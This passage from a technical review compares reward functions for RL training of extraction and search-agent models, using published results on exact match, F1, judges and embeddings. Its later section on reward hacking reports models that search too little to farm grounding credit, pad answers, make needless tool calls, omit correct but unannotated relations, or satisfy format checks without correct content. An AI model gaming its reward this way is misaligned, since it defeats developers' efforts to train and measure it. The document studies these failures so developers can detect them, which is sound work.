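But SCAE may help simply because it better prepares the model for the test prompt, which lists every event type in the schema, including many that do not occur in the text. During training, SCAE shows the model four different selections of absent types for each text. A control with the same variety across training steps, but one prompt per group, would show whether the variation within groups matters. SCAE also adds some noise, because an output can score higher than the others if its prompt has an easier selection. The selections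 are random, so this should not favour any particular kind of answer over many groups.

On M2E2, SCAE lowered the score from 43.5 to 30.2 with the basic reward, and the full reward's additional terms then raised it to 46.1. Much of the full reward's apparent benefit therefore comes from reversing the harm SCAE did on this dataset. Perhaps the changing lists of absent types led the model to report events in texts that had none, and the over-generation term discouraged this. Without M2E2, SCAE adds 6.6 points under the basic reward and 8.8 under the full one, while the full reward adds only 1.4 points with SCAE and subtracts 0.8 without it.

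In a second set of results in the paper's appendix, the full system scores 41.3 on M2E2 instead of 46.1 and averages 30.0 instead of 30.8. The 4.8-point difference on M2E2 is larger than the average gain from the richer reward.

SCAE would not apply directly to invoices, because the schema is the same for every document and has no absent types to vary. A developer could still count the groups in which all outputs earn the same reward, as Adjali and colleagues did during training. If these groups are common, a more detailed comparison rule may help less than a higher sampling temperature, larger groups or a better choice of documents.

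Training before reinforcement learning can matter as much as the reward. Ni and colleagues also applied their similarity reward to a model trained with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers instead of distillation on its probabilities. It scored 38.9 on ACEBench, compared with 53.0 after distillation. This 14.1-point gap is about as large as the one between the binary and similarity rewards. On BFCLv3, the first stage again made little difference, with scores of 50.4 and 51.7.

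In Li and colleagues' experiments, the first training stage mattered more than the reward. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning gave an F1 score of 42.2 for relations in SciER. A version in which the model first writes out a fixed outline of steps (find the entities, consider how they relate, then write the answer) scored 56.0 without any reinforcement learning. This gain of 13.8 points is more than twice the gain from replacing the F1 reward with the combined one. However, this version was also trained on several related tasks, such as finding entities only, so the outline may not account for the whole gain.

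Reinforcement learning with the combined reward then raised the score from 56.0 to 66.8, the best result in the study. No run started from the same model and used F1 alone as the reward, so it is unclear how much the combined reward contributed. The simpler reward might have achieved most of the same improvement.

### No direct test of embeddings

No published experiment appears to train the same extraction model once with exact match and once with embedding similarity and compare the resulting records. The experiments above measure similarity by ROUGE-L and other word overlap, and the detailed reward of Yuan and colleagues consists mostly of checks on form. None of these experiments uses embeddings or a judge model to compare extracted values with the gold values.

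The closest evidence on embedding rewards comes from free-text tasks. Pappone and colleagues used an embedding reward for explanations of exam answers, and Zhang and colleagues used one for translation and headlines. Success on these tasks would be a poor guide to extraction, because a good explanation can be worded in many ways, but a single changed digit makes an invoice total wrong.

A useful experiment would start from one fine-tuned model and vary the reward in small steps:

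| Arm | Numbers, dates and codes | Free text | What the step from the previous arm tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole record must match | Whole record must match | |
| 2 | Equality for each field | Equality for each field | Partial credit for the record |
| 3 | Equality for each field | ROUGE-L | Credit for similar wording |
| 4 | Equality for each field | Embedding cosine | Embeddings instead of word overlap |
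| 5 | Equality for each field | Judge model | A verdict on meaning instead of a distance |

Every arm should have the same validity gate and the same rule for blanks, since a difference in either could affect the results regardless of how values are compared. People would need to check the free-text fields in the test records, because any automatic score would favour the arm that trained on it. The results should also list wrong values, invented values and omissions separately, because a higher average can hide a shift from one kind of error to another, as it did in the runs by Adjali and colleagues.

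The experiment would need several runs per arm. If the scores of repeated runs have a standard deviation of s, and each arm has n runs, the standard error of the difference between two arms is

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

The seven ACEBench scores of Ni and colleagues have a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. They come from different settings rather than repeated runs, so this is only a rough guide to s. With three runs per arm, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points, and a difference would have to exceed about 3.4 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A gain as large as the one on ACEBench would be easy to detect, but detecting one as small as the 1.6 points that Adjali and colleagues got from adding word overlap would take about 14 runs per arm.

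Compute is probably not the main obstacle. Yuan and colleagues used 16 GPU-hours for one GRPO run with their 3-billion-parameter model. At that rate, five arms with three runs each would take 240 GPU-hours, or five days on a machine with two graphics cards, plus time for the judge model. Checking the free-text fields by hand might well take longer than the training.

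## Training experiments on short-answer questions

Researchers have compared rewards more often on question answering than on extraction. The model answers a question, such as who was US president in the year Citibank opened, and a program compares the short answer with a gold answer, usually after lowercasing both and removing punctuation. Scoring a text field from an invoice involves the same comparison, so these experiments help show how strict and lenient rules affect a model in training.

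The rest of the task is less like extraction. The model is not given a document and must search Wikipedia or the web, often several times, so it can run out of turns or tokens before it answers. The answer is also a single field, so exact match gives full credit or none. This makes it closer to a reward given only when the whole record is correct than to per-field equality.

### R1-Searcher's three rewards

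Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base to answer questions with a search tool. A short first stage rewarded the model for searching and for using the right format. The main stage rewarded the answer, and they compared exact match, containment and token F1 as rewards. The training questions came from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA (2Wiki), two collections of questions that require several facts. They tested on both collections and on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions of the same kind that were not used in training.

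| Test set and measure | Exact-match reward | Containment reward | F1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, exact match | 55.0 | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| HotpotQA, containment | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 2Wiki, exact match | 29.0 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
| 2Wiki, containment | 29.0 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| 2Wiki, F1 | 30.0 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Bamboogle, exact match | 24.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
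| Bamboogle, containment | 28.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| Bamboogle, F1 | 33.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| Average containment | 39.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |

F1 has the best average, 20.9 points above exact match, which Song and colleagues suggest is too strict for open-ended questions. Partial credit explains little of this gap, because containment is also all-or-nothing and comes within 1.1 points of F1. Tolerance of extra words may explain more, because an untrained model often puts the right answer inside a longer phrase. But because the containment reward tolerates extra words, it led the model to write long answers with irrelevant material around the right one.

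The exact-match model's deficit is also uneven. It trails the F1 model by only 3 points of exact match on HotpotQA but by 26 on 2Wiki, although it trained on both. Its F1 score on 2Wiki is only one point above its exact-match score, so almost all its answers there were either completely right or completely wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, without searching, gave an answer containing the right one to 32.6% of 2Wiki questions. The exact-match model may have relied on memory or guesses for these questions. A single bad run could also produce this pattern, and Song and colleagues report only one run per reward.

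The rewards also differed in scale. Exact match and containment gave +1 or −1, F1 gave a score between 0 and 1, and every version subtracted 2 for bad format. The format penalty therefore equaled the difference between a right and a wrong answer under exact match, and was twice the difference under F1. Scale probably isn't the main cause of the gap, because containment used the same scale as exact match and did well.

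### When the model stops answering

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (They are not the Xu and colleagues who wrote *TinyV*.) They rebuilt Search-R1, an earlier search agent that used exact match as its reward, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The training questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. They trained with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. In PPO, a second network predicts the reward, and each update depends on how far the actual reward is above or below that prediction.

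With F1 as the reward, training was unstable and the score sometimes dropped sharply. To find the cause, they looked separately at the two factors that make up accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of questions answered} \times \text{accuracy on answered questions}$$

The model answered fewer questions, but the share of its answers that were correct stayed fairly stable. If 45% of its answers are right and it stops answering half the questions, its overall accuracy falls to 22.5%.

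Their remedy, F1+, subtracts a small penalty for each missing action:

$$R_{\text{F1+}} = \text{F1} - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no search}] - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{no answer}]$$

A completely wrong answer after a search still gets 0, but a search with no answer now gets −0.1. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks.

| Reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
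| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1+ | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

Training with plain F1 as the reward gives lower scores than training with exact match, even when F1 is the test measure, though the two are nearly tied at 3B. F1+, which adds two penalties to F1, scores higher than both. However, Xu and colleagues did not try exact match with the same penalties, so the advantage of F1+ may come from the penalties alone. They also added both penalties at once, so it is unclear whether the penalty for skipping the search was necessary.

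Their results with REINFORCE, a simpler method without the prediction network, suggest that F1+ has only a small advantage. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, F1+ scored 44.2 at 7B and exact match scored 42.5. At 3B the scores were 33.1 and 32.8. (For exact match at 7B, the paper lists 43.7, which is the average of two group averages.)

### Why exact match did not collapse

Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse to F1 scoring a missing answer zero, the same as a wrong one, so that the model drifts towards not answering, which is simpler. But exact match also gives zero to both, and F1 should encourage guessing more than exact match does. The formula alone can't explain why training collapsed with F1 but not with exact match.

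As with blank fields, neither reward favours abstaining over answering. Favouring abstention would require a penalty for wrong answers, and *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses how training with such a penalty can collapse into abstention.

The more likely explanation is that nothing corrects the model once it starts leaving questions unanswered. If a question is so hard that the model nearly always gets it wrong, answering and not answering earn the same reward, and the model can drift randomly toward either. Because the same weights produce the answers to every question, a model that stops answering hard questions can also stop answering easier ones. The 0.1 penalty makes the rewards for answering and not answering differ.

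Exact match showed the same weakness in the study. PPO training on exact match collapsed when the prompt required the model to reason before each action, and the model ended up repeating itself or refusing to answer. GRPO with exact match often collapsed too. The stable exact-match run may therefore have depended heavily on its prompt, training method and luck.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) also show in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword* that the training method matters. They trained search agents with GRPO on token F1, giving no credit for badly formatted output. Their standard 7-billion-parameter run collapsed at step 58 of 205, producing garbled text rather than empty output. They attribute the collapse to an excess of negative advantages, which push the model away from its own outputs without giving it enough good ones to move towards. When they rebalanced the advantages and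 trained with the same reward, the run no longer collapsed, and the average F1 score rose from 49.2 to 56.7.

Rewarding only the final answer can also cause a model to stop searching. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), one system went from almost always searching to never searching within 100 training steps. It continued to answer questions, but its exact-match score fell from 26.0% to 21.8%.

### A very small model and a format floor

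Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, ran the most careful comparison of exact match and F1. They trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, which is about a ninth the size of the 7-billion-parameter models, using GRPO with groups of five outputs. All the training questions came from MuSiQue, a difficult dataset whose questions require linking two to four facts. They trained with three random seeds for each reward, which determined the data order and the random choices in sampling.

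Besides exact match and plain F1, they tested F1 with a floor for well-formed answers:

$$r = \begin{cases} \text{F1} & \text{if F1} > 0\\ 0.1 & \text{if F1} = 0 \text{ and the format is valid}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The next table shows the percentage of exact matches on 51,713 test questions, averaged over seven benchmarks. Each figure comes from the run's best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) in the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 9.2%.

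| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with floor | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 3.0 |
| F1 | 31.3 | 28.3 | 31.8 | 30.5 | 3.5 |
| Exact match | 30.1 | 26.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 5.2 |

The exact-match reward scores lowest with every seed, even though the test also measures exact match. If the reward made no difference, there would be a 1 in 27 chance of this result. The evidence is weaker than this, because Jayadas and colleagues chose the best checkpoints using the same questions on which they report results. They consider only one gap clearly larger than the resulting error, the 6.9 points between the exact-match and F1 rewards at seed 44.

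Training with the exact-match reward may also improve slowly at first. When the seed-44 runs continued to about 310 steps, the exact-match run rose to 31.8, slightly above the run with the floor at 30.9. Plain F1 reached 35.2, the best result in the study.

The slow start is probably due to the rarity of successes. Early in training, about 4.6% of attempts were exact matches. If attempts are independent, 79% of groups of five then contain no success, so exact match provides no training signal for GRPO in those groups. At the later success rate of about 21%, 31% of groups still contain no success. F1 can give different rewards to attempts that all fail to match exactly. Jayadas and colleagues did not record how often groups had equal rewards, and they note that larger groups might have helped as much as a different reward.

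The exact-match models also finished less often, failing to produce a usable answer 22.8% of the time on the four benchmarks that need several facts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. When models completed an answer after two searches, which was the most successful number, the exact-match models were right slightly more often than the others. The difference in unfinished answers between exact match and F1 would alone lower accuracy by about 12%, and the gap between their means in the table is 11%. These two figures cover different sets of benchmarks, but they suggest that exact match lowered accuracy mainly by teaching the models less about finishing, and did little harm to the answers they completed.

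The floor directly rewards finishing, and at seed 42 it raised the share of valid answers from 89.3% to 98.2%. Exact match rose by only 0.9 points, so most of the additional valid answers were wrong. During training at seed 44, the version with the floor had the highest peak reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak exact-match rate, 20.5%. Plain F1 peaked at a reward of 0.314 and an exact-match rate of 21.9%. A higher training reward is therefore not evidence that a formula works better, because the formulas give different rewards for the same answers.

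### A judge instead of F1

The F1 rewards above all measure string overlap. The best evidence on a semantic-similarity reward comes from Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO to search the live web, and compared token F1 with a reward from a judge model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which decided whether each answer was right. The judge gave much better results over three runs per reward. Like containment in R1-Searcher, the judge's reward was all-or-nothing and tolerated differences in wording.

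The authors measured success by the verdicts of a larger Gemini model, which agreed with the training judge on 97.6% of 1,176 answers. The test therefore favoured the judge reward, which optimises almost the same quantity. But the authors checked 100 of the larger model's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement, so the improvement is probably real. They also inspected the 28 answers on which the judges disagreed, and found that the training judge had wrongly rejected 11 and wrongly accepted 4. This comparison would miss mistakes that both judges made.

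Wan and colleagues also list cases where F1 fails on values that could easily appear in a record:

| Gold answer | Model's answer | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | No | 0.67 |
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | No | 0.67 |
| 56000 | 56,000 | Yes | 0 |
| 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres | Yes | 0 |

A reward that parses dates, numbers and units before comparing them would score all four correctly without a judge. The judge is more useful for answers such as "Trojans", which also got an F1 score of 0 against the gold answer "the Trojan side".

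This experiment had no exact-match arm, so it can't show how much better a judge is than exact matching. Adding a small reward for giving any answer, much like the floor that Jayadas and colleagues used, made almost no difference.

### Reconciling the results

The table summarises the direct comparisons of exact match and plain F1.

| Study | Model size | Training questions | Extra term for format or missing answers | Higher exact-match score |
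|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 7B | Selected as difficult | −2 for bad format | F1 |
| Xu and colleagues | 7B | Full mix | None | Exact match |
| Xu and colleagues | 3B | Full mix | None | Exact match, narrowly |
| Jayadas and colleagues | 0.8B | Difficult | None | F1 |

Model size doesn't explain the disagreement, because the two 7B comparisons had opposite results. The test measure doesn't explain it either, because the losing reward in each study also has the lower average F1.

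The success rate before training fits the results better. Song and colleagues selected questions by how many attempts an untrained 7-billion-parameter model needed to get one right. More than half of the questions needed over 20 attempts, and the rest needed 10 to 20. Exact matches were also rare in Jayadas and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues trained on full datasets, and their exact-match model eventually got 46% of Natural Questions and 43% of HotpotQA right. That model probably got enough exact matches to learn from, so F1 had less to add. This is a guess based on a few comparisons that differ in many other ways, but a developer can easily check it by counting exact matches in a sample of outputs before training.

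Format terms matter most when the model often fails to answer. At the start of training, the 0.8B model gave no valid answer in more than 70% of attempts, and a floor made it finish more often. F1+ helped a model that had stopped answering. But the lack of a format term doesn't reliably predict collapse. The 0.8B model did not stop answering when trained on plain F1, and the runs of Wu and colleagues collapsed despite a format gate. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) does report that a run trained on F1 alone collapsed, while one with several reward terms did not.

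The type of answer may also matter. PopQA, one of the seven benchmarks, asks mostly for short names, which resemble supplier names more than late-fee clauses. On PopQA, the exact-match reward beat plain F1 at both model sizes Xu and colleagues tested and, on average, in Jayadas and colleagues' runs (34.9 to 33.7, using the best checkpoint from each full run). F1 is less useful when the wording of a correct answer can hardly vary, and it gives credit for a name with an extra word. Early in training, Xu and colleagues' F1 model gave answers about 18% longer than their exact-match model did.

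### From one answer to a whole record

F1 helps in these experiments mainly by distinguishing between attempts when none is an exact match. In extraction, per-field equality already distinguishes between most imperfect records, so F1 should help less, except where nearly every output fails on the same free-text field.

Unfinished answers should also be less of a problem for an extraction model, since it reads one document and writes one output. Wu and colleagues note that collapse is more common when a model searches over several turns. But a very long record can still exceed the token limit and fail the validity gate.

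The model could still learn to avoid answering in single fields, which is harder to notice. If the rest of a record is good, GRPO also reinforces the token that left the late fee blank. The model could gradually stop filling in this field while the record remains valid and the average reward keeps rising. A developer can catch this by tracking how often each field is blank during training. A small penalty like the one in F1+ might help, but it would have to apply only where the gold record has a value, and it would also encourage guessing.

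## Reward hacking seen in training runs

The published cases of reward hacking are mostly researchers' accounts of their own runs, so they show that it can happen but not how often. Verma (2026) points out in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* that papers mostly describe the runs that worked. The book concentrates on runs that failed, so neither the papers nor the book gives a fair sample of training runs.

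### A search agent that searched too little

Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. The reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

$$R = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{action}$$

The F1 term is the answer's token F1. The grounding term rewards answer words that appear in the retrieved passages. The last three terms penalise the number of searches, repeated or similar queries, and malformed tool calls.

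| Step | Training score | Exact match on held-out questions | Grounding | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | About 26.8% | Improving | Controlled |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | About 88% | About 1 |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Bad | Misleading | Not given |

By step 1,000 the training score looked good, but the model was answering fewer questions correctly. Verma noticed the drop only by measuring exact match separately on held-out questions.

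Verma's text describes a model that searched a lot, but the table shows about one query, which is more consistent with the reward. A model that searches once avoids most of the cost penalty and all of the redundancy penalty, and can earn the grounding credit by answering with words from whatever passage it finds. One search is often too few for a question that links several facts. In the same project, raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on such questions by about 15 points.

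A penalty on each search can give a model a higher reward for searching less, even when its answers become less accurate. Suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward, a fully grounded answer adds 0.3, and each search subtracts 0.15. If three searches give a 50% chance of a right answer and one search gives 30%, the average reward for a fully grounded answer is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.35 with three searches and 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.45 with one.

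Standard GRPO can make this worse on hard questions. If every answer in a group is wrong and has an F1 of 0, the other four terms alone determine which answers are reinforced. Normalisation then amplifies even a small difference in grounding, so training strongly reinforces wrong answers that look well supported.

At step 1,302 the outputs became so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416, and Verma concluded that the structure of the reward was at fault. The second collapse shows that the limit wasn't the main problem. But the fall in accuracy and the collapse that followed may have had different causes, since a later run with a similar ungated reward got worse without collapsing.

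### The correctness gate

Verma's remedy was to multiply the four side terms by a gate that depends on F1:

$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\cdot\bigl(w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{action}\bigr)$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The gate is 0 for an answer that shares no words with the gold answer, so such an answer no longer receives any reward for grounding. The gate is 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

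In the example above, the gate reverses the order of the two strategies, if every wrong answer has an F1 of 0:

| Strategy | Right answers | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three searches | 50% | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| One search | 30% | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. The evidence that it also improved accuracy is weaker. Two evaluations of the best gated model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, one above and one below the 26.8% that the ungated run reached at step 500. Verma has not found out why the two evaluations differ. The model also used Clip-Cov, a method for keeping a model's outputs varied, so its performance may not be due to the gate alone.

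Verma also removed parts of the design one at a time. Without the gate, the model did worse but did not collapse. The variant with the gate fixed at a constant value did worst, though it amounts to an ungated sum with different weights. These results support the gate, but Verma ran each variant only once, so they could easily be misleading.

The original fall in accuracy, from 26.8% to 19.9%, may be partly noise. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, and later found that the best scores from those tests were 7 to 11 points lower on 500 questions. If both percentages come from tests of about 36 questions on each of six datasets, and the two samples are treated as independent, the drop is only about 1.7 standard errors. With 500 questions per dataset, the same drop would be more than six standard errors.

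### What the gate would do in extraction

An extraction reward might include a side term for pointing to the line of the invoice that contains each value. Without a gate, Output B could earn full credit on this term for pointing to the late-fee clause while misreporting its deadline. A gate based on token F1 would not prevent this, because any error in the correctness score carries over to the gate. B's clause has an F1 of 0.83, which sets its gate at 0.58, while A's correct paraphrase gets a gate of only 0.44. Requiring an exact match would close the gate for B, but also for A.

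The gate also removes penalties from completely wrong answers. When F1 is 0, the model gets no larger penalty for ten searches than for one, and no penalty for a malformed call. For tasks such as filling in web forms, Verma therefore recommends keeping the terms for format, safety and repeated actions outside the gate. Verma also warns that a model rewarded for each field it fills could keep filling fields and never submit the form, and suggests giving credit only after checking that the field contains the right value. An extraction reward for completeness needs the same check, or a model could earn credit by replacing every null with a guess.

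A gate cannot help a model that almost never gets anything right. If F1 is close to 0 on nearly every attempt, the side terms disappear too, leaving the model little to learn from. Verma advises starting with supervised fine-tuning, partial credit or easier examples.

### Combining several rewards

Weights do not fully control how much each term contributes. If grounding varies widely within a group and F1 hardly varies, grounding can determine the ranking even with a small weight. Adjali and colleagues standardised each term separately, which could prevent this, but Verma found that it worked worse because correctness then counted no more than redundancy.

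For example, in a group of two outputs, one is right after three searches, two of them similar, and the other is wrong after one search. They are equally grounded, and neither has malformed calls. After standardisation, the right answer gets +1 for correctness, −1 for cost and −1 for redundancy, for a total of −1. The wrong answer gets the opposite scores, for a total of +1. Training would reinforce the wrong answer, however small the original penalties were.

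Adjali and colleagues nevertheless got their best result with all their reward terms standardised in this way. The results may differ because several of their terms compared the output with the gold record, and so would often rise with F1. Verma's penalties for searching can directly conflict with F1, because finding the right answer may take more searches.

Removing all the side terms did not work for Verma either. In the F1-only run that collapsed, the model made many redundant searches, and Verma stopped it at around step 600. This isn't clearly reward hacking, because F1 gives no credit for searching. Verma attributes the collapse to training stalling when F1 no longer distinguishes between outputs, and argues that several different terms rarely all become uninformative at once. That is plausible, but the side terms help only if they favour better answers.

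### A needless function call

Ni and colleagues give an example of reward hacking in function calling. A model has looked up San Francisco airport in an earlier turn, and the user then asks for the airport's international code and number of runways. The model could answer directly, but it repeats the lookup.

The SWiRL-based step reward gives this call 1.0 because it looks like a valid response to the question. STAR's similarity reward gives it 0 because the gold response is a sentence with the answer and no function call. The exploit therefore comes from judging a step without enough regard for the conversation, not from giving partial credit for similar wording.

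Ni and colleagues say that a model trained on the step reward learns to make such unnecessary calls, but they give one example and do not report how often it happened. Their SWiRL-trained model scored only 0.6 points below the STAR model on BFCLv3. If it did make many unnecessary calls, they barely lowered its score on that benchmark.

STAR's reward may have a related loophole. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, when the gold response is plain text, the reward compares only the text and ignores any function calls. A model that wrote the right sentence and also repeated the lookup would get full credit. In such cases, checking that the output contains no calls would fix this.

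### Long answers under "exact match"

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report reward hacking under what they call exact match. They trained models to answer questions with a simulated search engine, in which a second language model writes the documents. In preliminary experiments, the models often wrote very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one.

This reward hack could not have worked under a strict equality test, so the reward in the preliminary runs was probably looser, a containment check like the one that led to long answers in R1-Searcher. For their evaluations, Sun and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it equals a gold answer after normalisation. Papers do not always use the term "exact match" strictly. Verma mentions a popular search system whose results use a lenient "cover-EM" measure, which raises scores by 5 to 15 points.

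Sun and colleagues replaced the reward with token F1, which lowers the score for every extra word. This should prevent very long answers, but it does not always remove the incentive to list alternatives. If the right answer is equally likely to be "Leeds" or "York", choosing one earns 0.5 on average, while writing "Leeds York" earns 0.67 every time. In the earlier example of "30 days" and "60 days", choosing one was better because even the wrong choice shared a word with the right answer. For fields containing short names, exact match after normalisation is safer than F1.

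### Learning what the annotators missed

A model can also exploit errors in the gold records, even if the comparison itself is strict. The clearest example in extraction comes from Sun (2026), in *When Does Consistency Pay Off?* (a different Sun from the lead author of *ZEROSEARCH*). The task is to find relations between the people, places and organisations in a document, such as who is married to whom. Sun fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and then trained it with GRPO on this reward:

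$$R = 0.7\,\text{F1} + 0.2\,\text{consistency} + 0.1\,\text{format}$$

F1 compares the extracted relations with the gold ones. Consistency measures how well the output follows rules such as "if A is married to B, then B is married to A".

On 998 documents from the standard DocRED benchmark, GRPO raised the F1 score by 0.025. Sun then scored the same outputs against Re-DocRED, which revises the annotations for those documents and adds many relations that the original annotators missed. Under the revised annotations, GRPO lowered F1 by 0.005, a change too small to distinguish from chance. About 20% of the relations that the model stopped extracting after training were true but missing from the original annotations. Training had improved the model's agreement with DocRED without making its extractions more accurate overall.

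The rule that explains why padding a list can raise the reward also explains why leaving out correct relations can. Leaving out an item raises the expected F1 score if the item's chance of being marked correct is below about half the current score. For a model with an F1 of 0.3, this threshold is 15%. If annotators usually overlook a certain kind of relation, its chance of being marked correct may be only 5%, even when the model is nearly always right. The model then gets a higher reward for leaving such relations out.

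This effect was much weaker on DWIE, a news dataset with more complete annotations. There, GRPO reduced the number of extracted relations by only 1.7%, and both precision (the share of extracted relations that are correct) and recall (the share of gold relations the model finds) improved.

Sun proposes counting, before training, the facts that the gold annotations imply but omit. If a gold record lists A as married to B but not B as married to A, one fact is missing. DocRED lacks 1.71 such facts per 100 gold relations, Re-DocRED 0.257, and DWIE 0.55, although the rules for DWIE are different. A similar check for invoices would count the gold records whose line items do not add up to the total.

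Annotations can do well on this check and still be incomplete. Re-DocRED added 22,754 relations to these documents, and Sun's rules could have derived only 6.8% of them. To find the rest, someone has to reread the documents. It is probably worth having a second person annotate a sample from scratch, particularly for lists, where omissions are easy to overlook.

### Rewards for consistency and format

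Sun's consistency term could have created another exploit. Suppose a document has ten gold relations, and the model extracts five, all correct. One is that A is married to B, but the model leaves out that B is married to A, so the output breaks the only rule that applies and its consistency score is 0. The F1 score is 0.67, which contributes 0.47 to the reward.

If an output to which no rule applies had a consistency of 1, the model could earn a higher reward by leaving out the marriage, even though it is correct. F1 would fall to 0.57, but the two terms together would give 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. If the consistency were 0 instead, the model could gain by adding relations just to trigger rules. Sun avoided both incentives by neutralising the consistency term when no rule applies.

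Even without such a loophole, consistency is a weak guide to accuracy. In a test without training, Sun told GPT-5.2 which rules its output broke and let it revise up to three times. Its consistency rose from 0.10 to 1.00, but its F1 score on DocRED fell from 0.298 to 0.294. On the revised annotations, F1 rose only from 0.286 to 0.296.

Format rewards can be just as misleading. Verma describes runs in which the format score reached 1.0 while accuracy stayed at 0. One cause is that the model learns the pattern of a valid answer without the content. An extraction model, for example, could return the right JSON fields with useless values. Another cause is that the grader is written for a different notation and rejects correct answers. It makes sense to check the grader first, because changing the weights won't fix it.

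Verma recommends giving format credit only for correct answers, and reducing its weight to 0 once about 95% of outputs have the right format. In GRPO, a format term already has no effect when every output in a group is correctly formatted, so removing it then would not improve accuracy. If all the values are wrong, the model needs partial credit for individual fields or more supervised training.

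### Embedding rewards and judges

No published report seems to document an extraction model exploiting an embedding reward during training. This is only weak evidence that such rewards are safe, because few people have trained extraction models with them, and an exploit would be hard to see if the same cosine similarity was also the test score. Frias found high cosine similarities for reversed instructions, which is a good reason to look for this problem.

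Verma argues that learned graders are easier to exploit than programs, but a learned grader can still be useful as an independent check. In one type of failure Verma describes, typically between steps 50 and 150, the outputs turn into repetition or nonsense while the training reward stays level or rises. A judge model that is not part of the reward gives these outputs lower scores. As fixes, Verma suggests a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, a penalty for repetition and a limit on length.

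The judge can reveal the failure because its scores aren't used to train the model. Using them as the reward would remove this advantage. A developer who needs a judge for the late-fee field could use one judge model for training and a different one for testing, and have people check a sample of the values that only one judge accepts and some that both accept.

### Finding exploits early

Verma recommends testing a reward on a few good, bad and nearly correct outputs before training, because developers can mistake a faulty reward for a model that isn't learning. They could test outputs A and B, and change the comparison rule if B scores higher. Other tests could include an empty record, a record with every field guessed, a list with duplicate items and a correct value in an unusual format.

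During training, Verma saves each output with the separate terms of its reward. The total alone would not have shown that the search agent was earning more for grounding while its answers got worse. For an invoice model, the equivalent would be to save a score for each field and the number of blanks and list items. Saving the full output and the version of the reward code also makes it possible to rescore old outputs after fixing a mistake. Sun similarly scored the same extractions against better annotations.

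## Trained extraction systems and providers' advice

Several teams have trained an extraction model with one reward and reported how much it improved, without training a second copy on a different reward. Such a result can show that reinforcement learning helped, but not that the method of comparing answers was the reason, since exact match might have worked as well as semantic similarity, or better. If the test score is also the training reward, it can't distinguish a model that extracts better from one that exploits the reward, so improvement on a separate measure is more convincing.

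### Better values or better syntax

Extract-0, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with an embedding-based reward, is the best-known case of a semantic-similarity reward in extraction. Godoy tested it on 1,000 held-out tasks. After supervised fine-tuning, its mean reward was 0.507 and 79.9% of its outputs were valid JSON. GRPO then raised the mean reward to 0.573 and the share of valid JSON to 89.0%.

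The 0.573 is an average of the reward used in training, not a share of correct values, and Godoy reports no independent measure alongside it. The test tasks are also synthetic and come from the same pipeline as the training data, which builds each task by combining fields from one or more passages of a document. Godoy held out individual tasks and mentions no split by document, so a test task may contain passages and fields that the model saw in training in other combinations.

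The two figures together allow a rough estimate of how much the values improved. If every invalid output scores zero, then

$$\text{mean reward} = \text{share of valid outputs} \times \text{mean reward per valid output}$$

Dividing the first column of the table by the second gives the third.

| Stage | Mean reward | Valid JSON | Reward per valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.232 | 42.7% | 0.543 |
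| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.507 | 79.9% | 0.635 |
| After GRPO | 0.573 | 89.0% | 0.644 |

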